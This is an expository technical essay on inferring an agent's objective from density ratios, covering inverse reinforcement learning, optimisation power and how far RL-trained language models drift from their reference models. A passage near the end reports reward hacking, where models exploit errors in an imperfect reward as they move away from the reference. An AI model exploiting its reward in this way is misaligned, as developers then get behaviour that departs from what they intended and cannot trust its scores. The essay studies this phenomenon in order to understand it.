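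The observer can avoid most of this coverage problem by using the agent's own policy as the reference. But g(x) is then the average reward the agent receives in state x, which is part of what the observer is trying to infer. It has to come from another source, such as records of patients' outcomes under standard care.

van der Laan and colleagues want confidence intervals as well as estimates, and their conditions are stricter. The agent must take every action in every state with at least some fixed minimum probability. Its record must cover the whole state space with at least some minimum density. And every action must be able to lead to every next state, again with a minimum density. Taken literally, the last condition excludes chess, where a move has only one result.

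The maximum-entropy model guarantees the first of these conditions when values are bounded, but the minimum probability can be tiny. If one of two actions is 9.2 nats better than the other, the agent takes the worse one about once in ten thousand choices.

### A shortage in the agent's record

The observer therefore still needs to see rare events, but now they are the times the agent chooses the alternative to the goal. Without them, the observer can't tell how much the agent prefers the goal. An agent that chooses the goal nine times in ten will choose the alternative about 100 times in 1,000 decisions, which is enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.1 nats. If the agent chooses the alternative only once in 10,000 decisions, a record of 1,000 will usually contain no example, just as the baseline record usually lacked the goal, and the estimated gap is again infinite.

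*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that its bound can be large for nearly deterministic agents and suggests keeping the estimated probabilities above some minimum. If the record contains no example of the alternative, a minimum of 0.001 gives a gap of 6.9 nats and 0.0001 gives 9.2, so the observer's choice of minimum determines the answer.

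If the reference action is also the agent's rarest, with probability p, the part of the bound that comes from estimating the agent's policy grows at least as fast as p^(−3/2) as p falls. Reducing p from 0.1 to 0.001 makes this part at least 1,000 times larger. Because it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, offsetting that increase takes at least a million times as much data. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may grow more slowly.

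The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, the earlier method that depends on examples of a reference action, by Sinong Geng and colleagues. Both methods used the same estimate of the agent's policy, in a simulated environment with known rewards:

| Recorded trajectories | Share of reference action | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
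| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With 40 available actions and 2,500 trajectories, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In another test with 20 actions, GenPQR also used a second dataset that contained outcomes but not actions. With 5,000 trajectories in this dataset, GenPQR's error fell from 0.44 to 0.21.

GenPQR clearly makes better use of the data, because it learns from every action. But the agents in these experiments were far from deterministic. The reference action made up 16% of the record even when it was supposed to be rare, and about 3% when there were 40 actions. The experiments do not test an agent that takes the alternative once in 10,000 decisions.

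### Close in behaviour, or close in reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for both kinds of closeness, and comparing them shows why near-determinism hurts. They study min-max inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward under which the agent's recorded behaviour falls least short of optimal. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to maximum likelihood. With finite data, the two are equivalent if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, the likelihood problem can have false optima, and the fast rate applies to the min-max problem.

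Their result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the observer knows the weight of the entropy bonus, and that no two sets of feature weights produce the same behaviour. The last assumption excludes the three rewards in the earlier table, unless the observer drops one of the two features. With n recorded trajectories, and once n is large enough, two quantities shrink in proportion to 1/n:

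- the KL divergence between the agent's trajectories and those of the fitted policy, apart from whatever error remains under the best reward in the class
- the squared error in the feature weights, measured in a norm that counts each direction according to how strongly it affects behaviour

Earlier results for inverse reinforcement learning gave the slower rate of 1/√n. The new result also doesn't require the agent to visit every state, because the norm gives little weight to what the agent's behaviour barely reveals.

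The running example has one feature, whether the agent chooses the goal. If it does so with probability p, the norm multiplies the squared error in the reward gap by p(1 − p). If we observe 100,000 decisions and ignore constant factors, the KL divergence in behaviour is guaranteed to be at most about 0.00001 nats, whether the agent chooses the alternative once in ten decisions or once in 10,000. The error in the reward gap is guaranteed to be at most about 0.01 nats for the first agent and 0.3 nats for the second. For the second agent, the guarantees also apply only once the number of decisions reaches some multiple of 10,000.

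So an observer can predict a nearly deterministic agent very accurately while knowing little about how strongly it prefers what it does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, with deterministic transitions and a correct model, no method can improve on the rate for estimating the reward by more than a logarithmic factor. The difficulty comes from the data, so a better estimator would not remove it.

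### When the data do not determine the answer

Under thin coverage, the error shrinks as the record grows, but neither more records from the original system nor clipping the estimates would distinguish the three rewards in the table. If two objectives give every possible record the same probability, any procedure applied to the record produces the same distribution of answers under both, so a procedure that is usually right under one is usually wrong under the other. Clipping narrows this distribution, and more data narrow it further, without changing which objectives fit.

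Statisticians call such a quantity partially identified, and report the range of values that fit the data. Chen and colleagues argue that a range is the correct answer when support is missing, not a sign that the method is too weak. They also warn that an observer who treats thin overlap as missing support discards usable information and reports a wider range than necessary.

In a simple case of off-policy evaluation, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a new policy would spend 90% of its time in situations that the old record covers, with an average reward of 0.6 there. If nothing is known about the remaining 10%, the overall average lies between 0.54 and 0.64, and no amount of data from the old policy will narrow that range. Assuming that rewards in the uncovered situations differ by at most 0.2 from the covered average narrows it to between 0.58 and 0.62. Chen and colleagues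 describe how Khan and colleagues calculate the narrowest possible limits under this kind of smoothness assumption.

As long as the goal is missing from the baseline record, the original comparison with the uncontrolled system also gives a lower limit on the value gap (about 8.0 nats after 1,000 transitions), but no upper limit.

### Sets of rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, the corresponding range is the feasible set, which contains every reward that explains the agent's behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) credits the idea to Metelli and colleagues (2021). The set is very large if the observer assumes that the agent takes the best action, without an entropy bonus. If the agent always chooses the goal, the observer can then conclude only that the goal is at least as good as the alternative, and a reward of zero everywhere always belongs to the set.

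Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the set of rewards that make an agent's choices optimal can take at least one observation per state, even when the only unknown is a single number. For example, an agent might face 1,000 states with two actions each, where the first action gives a reward of θ and the second gives 0. If the agent takes the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1 (the largest reward they allow). If it takes the second action in one state and the first in the rest, θ must be 0. An observer who has seen the first action in 999 states still can't tell which of these sets is right.

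They propose measuring how badly a candidate reward fits, rather than only checking whether it fits exactly. The measure is how much reward the agent would be giving up if the candidate were its true reward. Suppose the agent eats a muffin when it could have had cake. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is slightly wrong, because the agent would be giving up only 0.01. A reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is much worse, because the agent would be giving up 1. In the problem with 1,000 states, an agent with θ = 1 that is equally likely to start in any state loses only 0.001 on average from a single exception, so the observer can tolerate the exception.

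An algorithm can then check whether each candidate reward's misfit is below a chosen threshold. If the observer can explore the environment and a small number of features describes it, the amount of exploration needed does not depend on the number of states. When the observer has only a fixed record, Lazzati and colleagues need a more cautious definition of misfit, and their guarantee again weakens as the least-covered situations become rarer.

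The measure can rule out objectives but is a poor way to choose among those that remain. A reward of zero everywhere has no misfit, and dividing any reward by 100 also divides its misfit by 100. An observer therefore has to decide which candidates to test and on what scale.

### The average of the set

Somebody who has to act usually wants a single reward function to act on. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask how to carry an agent's behaviour over to a new environment when many rewards explain it. They argue that picking an arbitrary reward from this feasible set is too optimistic, and that preparing for the worst one can be too conservative and hard to compute. They recommend using the average, or centroid, of a bounded part of the set.

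The average depends on where the boundary is. A natural choice gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any data. They therefore limit the agent's values and the advantages of its actions instead of the rewards, which gives every policy the same weight in the original environment. The averages then have simple formulas, apart from scale:

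- For an agent that always takes the best action, the average reward is 1 for each action it took in a state it visited, and 0 for the other actions there.
- For a maximum-entropy agent, the average reward is ln π(u|x), the same reward from which GenPQR starts.

An observer can calculate the first exactly after seeing each state that the agent visits. The second requires estimating the probabilities of rare actions. The observer has to supply a lower limit on those probabilities, and the sample size in the guarantee is inversely proportional to that limit.

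Both formulas reward the agent's actions rather than their results. Lazzati and Metelli tested them on a 10-by-10 grid with perfect knowledge of the agent's policy, then reversed every arrow action. The resulting policies tended to repeat the actions the agent had taken in the original grid. That is reasonable if the agent liked the actions themselves, but not if it used them to reach a particular place. In the earlier table, the average reward predicts that the agent will still choose the goal 90% of the time after the goal starts ejecting it. An agent that wants to be at the goal would choose it only 55% of the time.

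### Limits too wide to act on

The main complaint about sets and bounds is that they can be too wide to support a decision. Suppose the observer of the agent in the table knows that going elsewhere has a reward of zero and that every reward is between −3 and 3. The rewards that fit the agent's behaviour then imply a chance of between 8% and 95% that it will choose the goal after the change. This range is almost no help in deciding whether to make the change. The likelihood fit gives a single figure only because the observer has assumed a value for g.

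New observations can narrow the range if they come from a different environment. Lazzati and colleagues mention earlier proposals to collect demonstrations in several environments for this purpose. In the example, 1,000 decisions after the change would show whether the agent chooses the goal 55% or 90% of the time. That would tell us whether it wants to be at the goal or only likes the move.

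## Whether stronger optimisation hides or reveals an objective

The more capable an agent is, the more rarely the baseline produces the agent's typical outcomes. The sampling problems described so far suggest that this makes the agent's objective harder to infer. But it could also make the objective easier to infer, because an outcome that almost never happens without the agent and regularly happens with it is probably one the agent is aiming at.

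### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this argument into a number. The calculation needs a ranking of the outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and a baseline probability for each. Add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent got. The optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that total, so its unit is the bit (0.69 nats):

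optimisation power = log₂[ 1 / b(outcomes at least as good) ]

An agent that gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes has exerted 2 bits of optimisation, because the baseline would do at least as well a quarter of the time. In the running example, reaching the goal takes 13.3 bits, and ending up elsewhere takes none because every possible outcome is at least as good. Winning the earlier game, which has 18 actions and only one winning sequence of 20 moves, takes 83 bits.

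The number of bits of optimisation also determines how much baseline data an observer needs. If an outcome takes n bits, the baseline does as well once in 2ⁿ tries, so the observer needs about 2ⁿ baseline samples for each comparable outcome. Each extra bit doubles the number of samples needed. For an agent that always gets such an outcome and otherwise leaves the dynamics unchanged, Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of exp(KL) samples gives the same figure.

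Yudkowsky emphasises that a highly optimised event is strong evidence of an optimisation process. In the running example, suppose an observer starts with odds of one in a million that the agent is in control. Each transition to the goal multiplies those odds by 9,000. After one transition they are still below 1 in 100, but after two they are 81 to 1 in favour, and after three 729,000 to 1.

### Where the log-ratio stops rising

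The case that optimisation hides an objective starts from the agent's transition law. Write G for the scaled value gap, βγ[V(goal) − V(elsewhere)], and b for the baseline probability of the goal. The agent's probability of reaching the goal is then

π(goal) = b exp(G) / [ b exp(G) + 1 − b ]

As G grows, this probability approaches 1 and the log-ratio for the goal approaches −ln b, which is 9.210 here. The last column of the table shows how much agent data an observer who already knows b exactly needs to estimate G with a typical error of 0.1 nats.

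| Value gap G (nats) | Agent's probability of the goal | Log-ratio for the goal | Log-ratio for elsewhere | Agent transitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | −0.002 | 50,000 |
| 9.2 | 0.5 | 8.5 | −0.7 | 400 |
| 11.4 | 0.9 | 9.105 | −2.3 | 1,100 |
| 15 | 0.997 | 9.207 | −5.8 | 33,000 |
| 20 | 0.99998 | 9.210 | −10.8 | 4.9 million |

When the gap increases from 11.4 to 20, the agent's odds of reaching the goal rise more than 5,000-fold, but the log-ratio for the goal rises by only 0.1. Above a gap of 20, the log-ratio depends on how rare the goal is under the baseline and hardly at all on how much the agent values it. The difference in log-ratio between an agent with a gap of 20 and one with a gap of 200 would be too small to measure.

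Optimisation power doesn't distinguish these agents either, because every arrival at the goal counts for 13.3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) attributes this to the measure's use of a ranking of outcomes. Intuitively, the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but its rank is the same in both cases.

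The post considers a fix by John Wentworth, which assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. An action's extra bits over another action then equal its extra utility, so doubling the scale of the utilities doubles the bits. The unknown β causes the same problem for inferred value gaps.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example of how far rarity can differ from effort. One button brings about the best possible world, and a button next to it produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more bits of optimisation.

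The log-ratio for elsewhere has no such limit. It falls by almost one nat for every nat added to G, so the remaining information about the strength of the preference lies in the agent's failures, which become rarer by a factor of about e each time. The agent with a gap of 15 misses the goal once in 328 tries, and the agent with a gap of 20 misses it once in 48,500.

The last column also shows that very weak agents reveal little. An agent reveals the most per transition when its value gap just offsets the goal's rarity, so it succeeds half the time. Making a weak agent stronger therefore makes its value gap easier to estimate until it reaches that success rate, and harder after that.

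### Evidence from imperfect agents

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove a related result in *Human irrationality* for a person choosing between two actions. A perfectly rational person may choose the same action under many possible rewards, and so reveal nothing about which of them is the true one. A Boltzmann-rational person, who takes better actions more often but not always, can have a different choice probability for each reward, and so reveal it completely. The proof assumes that the observer knows those probabilities exactly, so it does not address the problem of waiting for rare mistakes.

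They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. Complete knowledge of the reward would be worth 1.39 nats.

| Driver's planning horizon (steps) | Information about the reward (nats) | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Return from optimising the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

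The driver with the longest horizon merged in much the same way under all four rewards. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed, so this mistake gave the observer evidence about the reward. The last two columns come from a different inference method. In these columns, a score of 1 means that the inferred reward points in the true direction or, for the return, that the resulting behaviour is as good as possible. With the seven-step driver, the inferred reward was mostly wrong but still produced fairly good driving, so an observer who judged the inference by the driving alone could easily miss the error.

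An agent's mistakes help an observer infer its objective only if the observer models them correctly. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as if they were only noisy could give a worse estimate of their objective than ignoring their behaviour altogether. In one of their grid worlds, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer using a Boltzmann model would conclude that the two rewards are about equal. Modelling the right type of bias often gave a much better estimate, even when the assumed degree of bias was wrong.

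### Detecting that an agent is steering

The two arguments are compatible because an observer can detect steering without measuring its strength. Detection only requires the baseline probability to be low, and the observer doesn't need to know how low it is.

Suppose the observer has ten transitions from each process, and the agent reached the goal nine times while the baseline never did. If both sets came from the same process, all nine would fall in the agent's set only about once in 17,000 times. This is enough to detect a difference between the agent and the baseline, but measuring the ratio to within 10% would take a million baseline transitions. Detection also works under missing support, where there is no ratio to measure. It still works if the ratio is capped at 10, because the cap leaves a large difference between the agent and the baseline.

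The observer needs some idea of the target before seeing the data. Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin tosses that produce a random-looking string. If a mind wanted exactly that string, this would be 30 bits of optimisation, but anyone who picks the target afterwards could say the same of any string. Yudkowsky therefore requires a description of the mind's goal and power to shorten the description of what happens by at least its own length. Some of the evidence then goes towards identifying the target, and only the rest supports the existence of an optimiser.

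Suppose the baseline reaches each of 10,000 next states with equal probability, and an agent may be steering towards one of them with 90% success. An observer who has no idea which one learns nothing from the first transition about whether the agent is steering, because every state is just as likely with or without steering. But if the second transition leads to the same state, the odds of steering rise by a factor of about 8,100.

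A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to using the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one observed. Bayes' rule compares the probability of the observed outcome itself under each hypothesis. If any optimiser in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection matters more for very capable agents, since an outcome that is good relative to the baseline may be worse than they would achieve.

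Evidence against the baseline is also not always evidence for an agent. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a valve has worked loose and one in a million that an agent is present. With a loose valve, the uncontrolled system would reach the goal nine times in ten. Each new transition supports both explanations equally, so a loose valve remains about 1,000 times more likely than an agent, however many times the system reaches the goal. Estimating the old baseline more precisely would not help, because the observer doubts whether it still applies.

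The observer can distinguish between these explanations by interfering with the system. According to Yudkowsky, describing a system as an optimiser is better than explaining it mechanically when we can disturb it enough that we can no longer follow its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. If somebody blocks the pipe, a capable agent might find another route, but a loose valve will not. The more kinds of interference the system overcomes, the stronger the evidence that it is steering towards an outcome.

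The commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* who described the two buttons also argues that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a measure of optimisation needs a baseline that reflects this. This seems too pessimistic for detection, because the observer doesn't have to choose between baselines if every plausible one makes an outcome very unlikely. The commenter is closer to the truth about measuring a preference, since each tenfold change in the baseline probability changes the inferred gap by 2.3 nats.

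### Telling a goal from a state on the way to it

The agent's objective is harder to establish, because a capable agent also regularly visits states that it values only for what they lead to. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which is highly optimised although people value it little for its own sake.

Suppose the goal in the running example is a lever that always delivers food, and an agent such as a trained rat presses it nine times in ten. The log-ratio for pressing the lever is 9.1. The log-ratio for the food's arrival is 0, because food follows every press, whether deliberate or accidental. An observer who took the transition with the highest ratio as the objective would conclude that the rat's objective is pressing the lever rather than getting food.

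Fitting reward and value together doesn't solve the problem. If food comes only from the lever, nothing in the record compares food with any other destination, so the observer can move reward between the lever and the food without changing the predicted behaviour. This is an exception to Dvijotham and Todorov's claim that behaviour determines the reward in their model. The table ignores discounting and gives rewards in nats, with a reward of zero for going elsewhere:

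| Reward for the lever | Reward for the food | Chance of pressing | Chance after someone disconnects the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 11.4 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| −5 | 16.4 | 90% | About 1 in 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the rat has learned of the change. Before the change, a method that reports sets of rewards would correctly include all three rows. Disconnecting the food distinguishes them, but none of the ways of improving the ratio could, because even the exact ratio was the same for all three.

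The identity can distinguish a goal from a state on the way to it if the agent can leave the path between them. Suppose a vault lies behind a door. The uncontrolled system reaches the door once in 100 tries and, from there, the vault at the same rate. An agent that values only the vault, at 11.4 nats, reaches the door nine times in ten. The log-ratio is 4.5 for the step to the door and 4.6 for the step to the vault, so judged by these ratios alone, the door looks almost as attractive as the vault. With exact data, the identity correctly gives the door a value of 6.8 but a reward of 0.

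That calculation, however, depends on how often the agent turns back at the door, which happens only about once in 910 visits. A stronger agent would turn back even more rarely, so the observer would need a longer record to distinguish what the agent wants from what it merely passes through. If an experimenter starts the baseline at the door, as Uchibe did with positions from human games, the observer no longer has to wait for the baseline to get there, but the agent still rarely turns back there.

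More capable agents with different objectives are also more likely to pass through the same intermediate states. If a hundred different treasures lie behind the door, agents that want different ones will all reliably go through it. Seeing them at the door shows that they want something beyond it, but the observer has to follow them further to learn which treasure each one wants.

### Measuring how strongly the agent prefers the goal

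Growing capability causes the most trouble when estimating the strength of a preference, because the observer then lacks rare events on both sides. With 1,000 transitions from the baseline and 1,000 from an agent with a gap of 20 nats, the baseline record probably contains no arrivals at the goal and the agent's record probably contains no failures. In that case, adding 0.5 to each count gives an estimated gap of 15.2 nats for this agent and for any stronger one. The records support a lower limit of about 11.6 nats, but no upper limit.

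Capping the ratio makes the problem worse because it removes the scale. Telescoping and penalties give an estimate only if their assumptions connect the missing events to ones that did occur. With a closer baseline, we can measure how much more strongly one agent responds than another with the same objective, but none of these methods recovers the missing failures from the same record.

An experimenter can sometimes make failures more common by making the goal harder to reach. If the uncontrolled system would reach the goal only once in 485 million tries, the agent with a gap of 20 nats would succeed about half the time, and 400 of its transitions would be enough to estimate the gap to within 0.1 nats. This works only if the experimenter knows the baseline odds by construction, for example because a random-number generator sets them. Estimating them from baseline samples to within 10% would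 take about 49 billion tries.

Even then, the failures have to come from the trade-off in the model, in which the agent accepts some misses because preventing them would require too much KL divergence. If the agent's motor instead jammed once in 1,000 tries regardless of the agent's objective, the observer would infer a gap of about 16.1 nats whether the true gap was 20 or 200. If the motor succeeded at most nine times in ten, the inferred gap would be 11.4 nats in both cases. Because these failures reflect the motor's reliability, more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

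*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) models a decision-maker who starts with a leaning and gathers evidence about two options. The probability of choosing the worse option falls exponentially as the evidence grows. The model measures the intensity of the preference by comparing the choice probabilities before and after deliberation, much as the running example compares the baseline's odds with the agent's. This measure therefore has the same shortage of errors when preferences are strong.

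Response times can add information when the choices are nearly always the same. *Time will tell* (2018) explains that people tend to take longer to discover that they are indifferent than to recognise a clear preference. Two people who always choose the same option may therefore differ in how quickly they choose it. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to learn the strength of human preferences as well as their order.

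This replaces one assumption about behaviour with another. *Time will tell* warns that wrongly assuming symmetric noise in people's choices can lead to false conclusions about what they prefer. The method also needs an agent whose decision time varies with the difficulty of the choice, so it can't be used on a program that does the same amount of computation before every move.

### Predicting behaviour in unvisited states

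Greater capability can also leave more of an agent's behaviour unobserved. In the game with one winning sequence, an agent that always wins moves from only 20 positions. If every wrong move leads to a different position, 340 positions are one wrong move away, and its record contains none of them. A learner that finds each winning move 90% of the time leaves the winning path in 88% of its games, so its record also includes moves made after a mistake. Random play covers many of the early positions but hardly any of the late ones.

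Lazzati and Metelli derived an average reward for an agent that always takes the best action. In a state missing from the agent's record, their algorithm gives each of the A available actions the same reward, 1/A. That is a reasonable default, but it contains no information about the agent's preferences in that state. Somebody who later uses the reward to choose actions could easily mistake the default for a finding that the agent is indifferent.

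A method that shares features between states can make a more specific prediction, but neither record can be used to test it in the positions where it matters. Reporting a set of rewards at least shows the range of behaviour that remains possible, though the range may be too wide to be useful. If the experimenter can control the game, a better option is to make a wrong move on the agent's behalf and watch how it continues, because more perfect games would not show how it plays after a mistake.

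## How far trained language models move from their reference model

Language models are good for testing whether capable agents drift far enough from their baselines for ratio estimates to fail, because an observer who can run the models doesn't have to estimate the ratio from samples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An observer can therefore compute the density ratio of any text from its probabilities under the trained model and under the reference model, from which training started.

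### The reward implied by a tuned model

Developers often train a language model to maximise a reward r(x, y) for giving response y to prompt x, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

In this field β is the price of one nat, which earlier sections wrote as 1/β. If the whole response counts as a single step, the argument that solved the linearly solvable model also applies here. As *BSO* (2026) explains, the optimal policy then implies the reward

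r(x, y) = β ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used training method from 2023, relies on this cancellation. It trains the model so that its log-ratios predict which of two responses people prefer. The method therefore needs no separate reward model.

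Suppose, as in the running example, that the reference model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 tries and the tuned model does so nine times in ten. The implied reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is 11.4β. The developer knows β and so can determine the scale of the rewards, which an outside observer could not infer. With a β of 0.04, one of the settings in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), the gap is 0.46.

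This calculation assumes that training reached the optimum. Suppose a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, β was 0.04, and training raised the success rate from 12% to 96%. The calculation would give a reward gap of 0.21, although the true gap is 1. At the optimum, the odds of success would have grown by a factor of e²⁵, and the model would almost never fail. The log-ratio therefore depends partly on how far training progressed. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, also complicates the conversion from log-ratios to rewards because it rescales the rewards within each group.

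Some developers drop the penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a successor to GRPO, does so, which leaves no β for the formula. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) study a simple case where each response is either right or wrong. They prove that, under certain conditions, training without a penalty converges to the policy closest to the reference model, in KL divergence, among those that always succeed.

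If the model can represent any distribution, that policy keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses and drops the incorrect ones. Every correct response then has a log-ratio of ln(1/p), where p is the reference model's success rate. This is 2.1 nats for a question with a success rate of 12% and 9.2 nats for one with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, although correct answers to both earned the same reward.

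### Exact ratios for very improbable text

A computed ratio can be a poor guide to reward where the reference probability is tiny. Suppose training raises the probability of some response from e⁻¹⁵ to e⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 22,000) without ever sampling it. The implied reward rises by 5β, even though the response was never rewarded. Its probability rose because of how the network generalises from training on other responses.

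Preference data collected in advance have the same weakness. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) argues that a KL penalty is not enough to stop a model from exploiting errors about responses that the data barely cover, so the model's quality can fall as it moves away from the reference model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that aggressively optimising an imperfect reward harms true quality once the KL divergence is large. An observer who infers a reward from the resulting log-ratios would recover the exploited error along with the intended reward.

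Developers often use one program to generate responses and another to train on them, and the two can compute different probabilities for the same text. The training library in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* corrects for this with the ratio of the two probabilities, but gives a response no weight if the ratio exceeds 3 (a log-ratio of 1.1 nats). *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models whose response probabilities researchers can only approximate. One common KL estimator, which contains an exponential of the log-ratio, prevented the model from learning, while a penalty equal to half the squared log-ratio was stable.

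### Drift per token and per response

Averaging the log-ratio over sampled responses gives a good estimate of the KL divergence between two language models. Computing it exactly requires a sum over every possible response, which *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes as intractable in most cases. In the running example, an observer who could compute both probabilities for 1,000 of the agent's transitions would estimate the 8.0 nats to within about 0.1. Transitions with large log-ratios are common in the agent's record, so the observer doesn't have to wait for the baseline to make them.

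The rule of thumb that classifiers fail above about 20 nats therefore does not limit this calculation, but it matters to an observer who has only samples of text from the two models. The divergence may reach 20 nats quickly, because small changes per token add up. A response of 1,000 tokens reaches it if the average token contributes 0.02 nats, and a response of 16,000 tokens needs only about 0.001 nats per token.

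Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, report figures that show how large such changes can be. They studied ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that underwent unusually long reinforcement learning, and its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Both models computed the probability of solutions that two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, had written for olympiad mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues report the result as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −ln(probability) per token, so the logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities gives the average log-ratio per token:

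| Who solved the problem | Author of the text | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, ProRL | Log-ratio per token (nats) | Tokens needed for a 20-nat change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ProRL | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 1.28 | 0.10 | 210 |
| Only ProRL | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.65 | 1.38 | 0.18 | 110 |
| Only base | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.17 | 1.25 | −0.07 | 300 |
| Only base | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.51 | 1.83 | −0.19 | 100 |
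| Neither | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.62 | 1.94 | −0.18 | 110 |
| Neither | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.98 | 9.55 | −0.47 | 40 |

These figures show that training raised or lowered the probability of a few hundred tokens of ordinary mathematical reasoning by a factor of e²⁰, but they are not KL divergences, which would require averaging over ProRL's own text. Whether the probability rises or falls depends heavily on whose text it is. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three other trained models with their base models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The log-ratios had a long positive tail on text by the trained models and a long negative tail on text by the base models.

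Most tokens contribute almost nothing to the divergence between a trained model and its reference model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained models' responses to AIME problems. The next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for a more tightly constrained version called SimpleRL. Inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's text recovered the accuracy gain from training.

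The team measured differences by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with an even mixture of the two. The relative density ratio also uses a mixture and has the same drawback of being bounded. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however extreme the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If training raises the probability of one of two possible tokens from 50% to 90%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.10 nats and the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. About 54 such changes add up to a KL divergence of 20 nats, and they would affect only about 1% of the positions in a 5,000-token response. So a response can be far from the reference model even if nearly all of its tokens are unaffected.

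The changes are largest near the start of a response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also found this pattern when it measured the KL divergence at each position, and traced it to opening phrases that lead a model into careful reasoning. When the experimenters forced such an opening during training, Qwen3-4B reached the same accuracy in 100 training steps instead of 300. Like the lever in the earlier rat example, the opening phrase has a high ratio because of what follows it, not because training rewarded the wording itself.

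Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning moves a model further than supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to copy given answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning produced a much smaller KL divergence than fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty. They attribute this to the source of the training text, since reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already produces. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning moves the language of the responses further than fine-tuning does, especially on novel tasks.

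These positions may be compatible. A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't constrain the wording, so the wording can drift. The theorem in *RL's Razor* identifies the successful policy closest to the base model, but even that policy can be far away. If the base model succeeds at a task once in 10²⁵ tries, the distance is 58 nats.

### Solutions the base model practically never samples

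The probability of one particular text is weak evidence of whether a model could have solved the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models usually give every token a positive probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. At a perplexity of 1.2, a response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about e⁻¹⁸². The base model will almost certainly never write that exact text again, but it may write one of many others that reach the same answer, just as many routes led to the same corner in the earlier city walk.

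Researchers usually measure how often a model finds any correct answer with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. This measures reliability when k = 1, and whether the model can find a solution at all when k is large.

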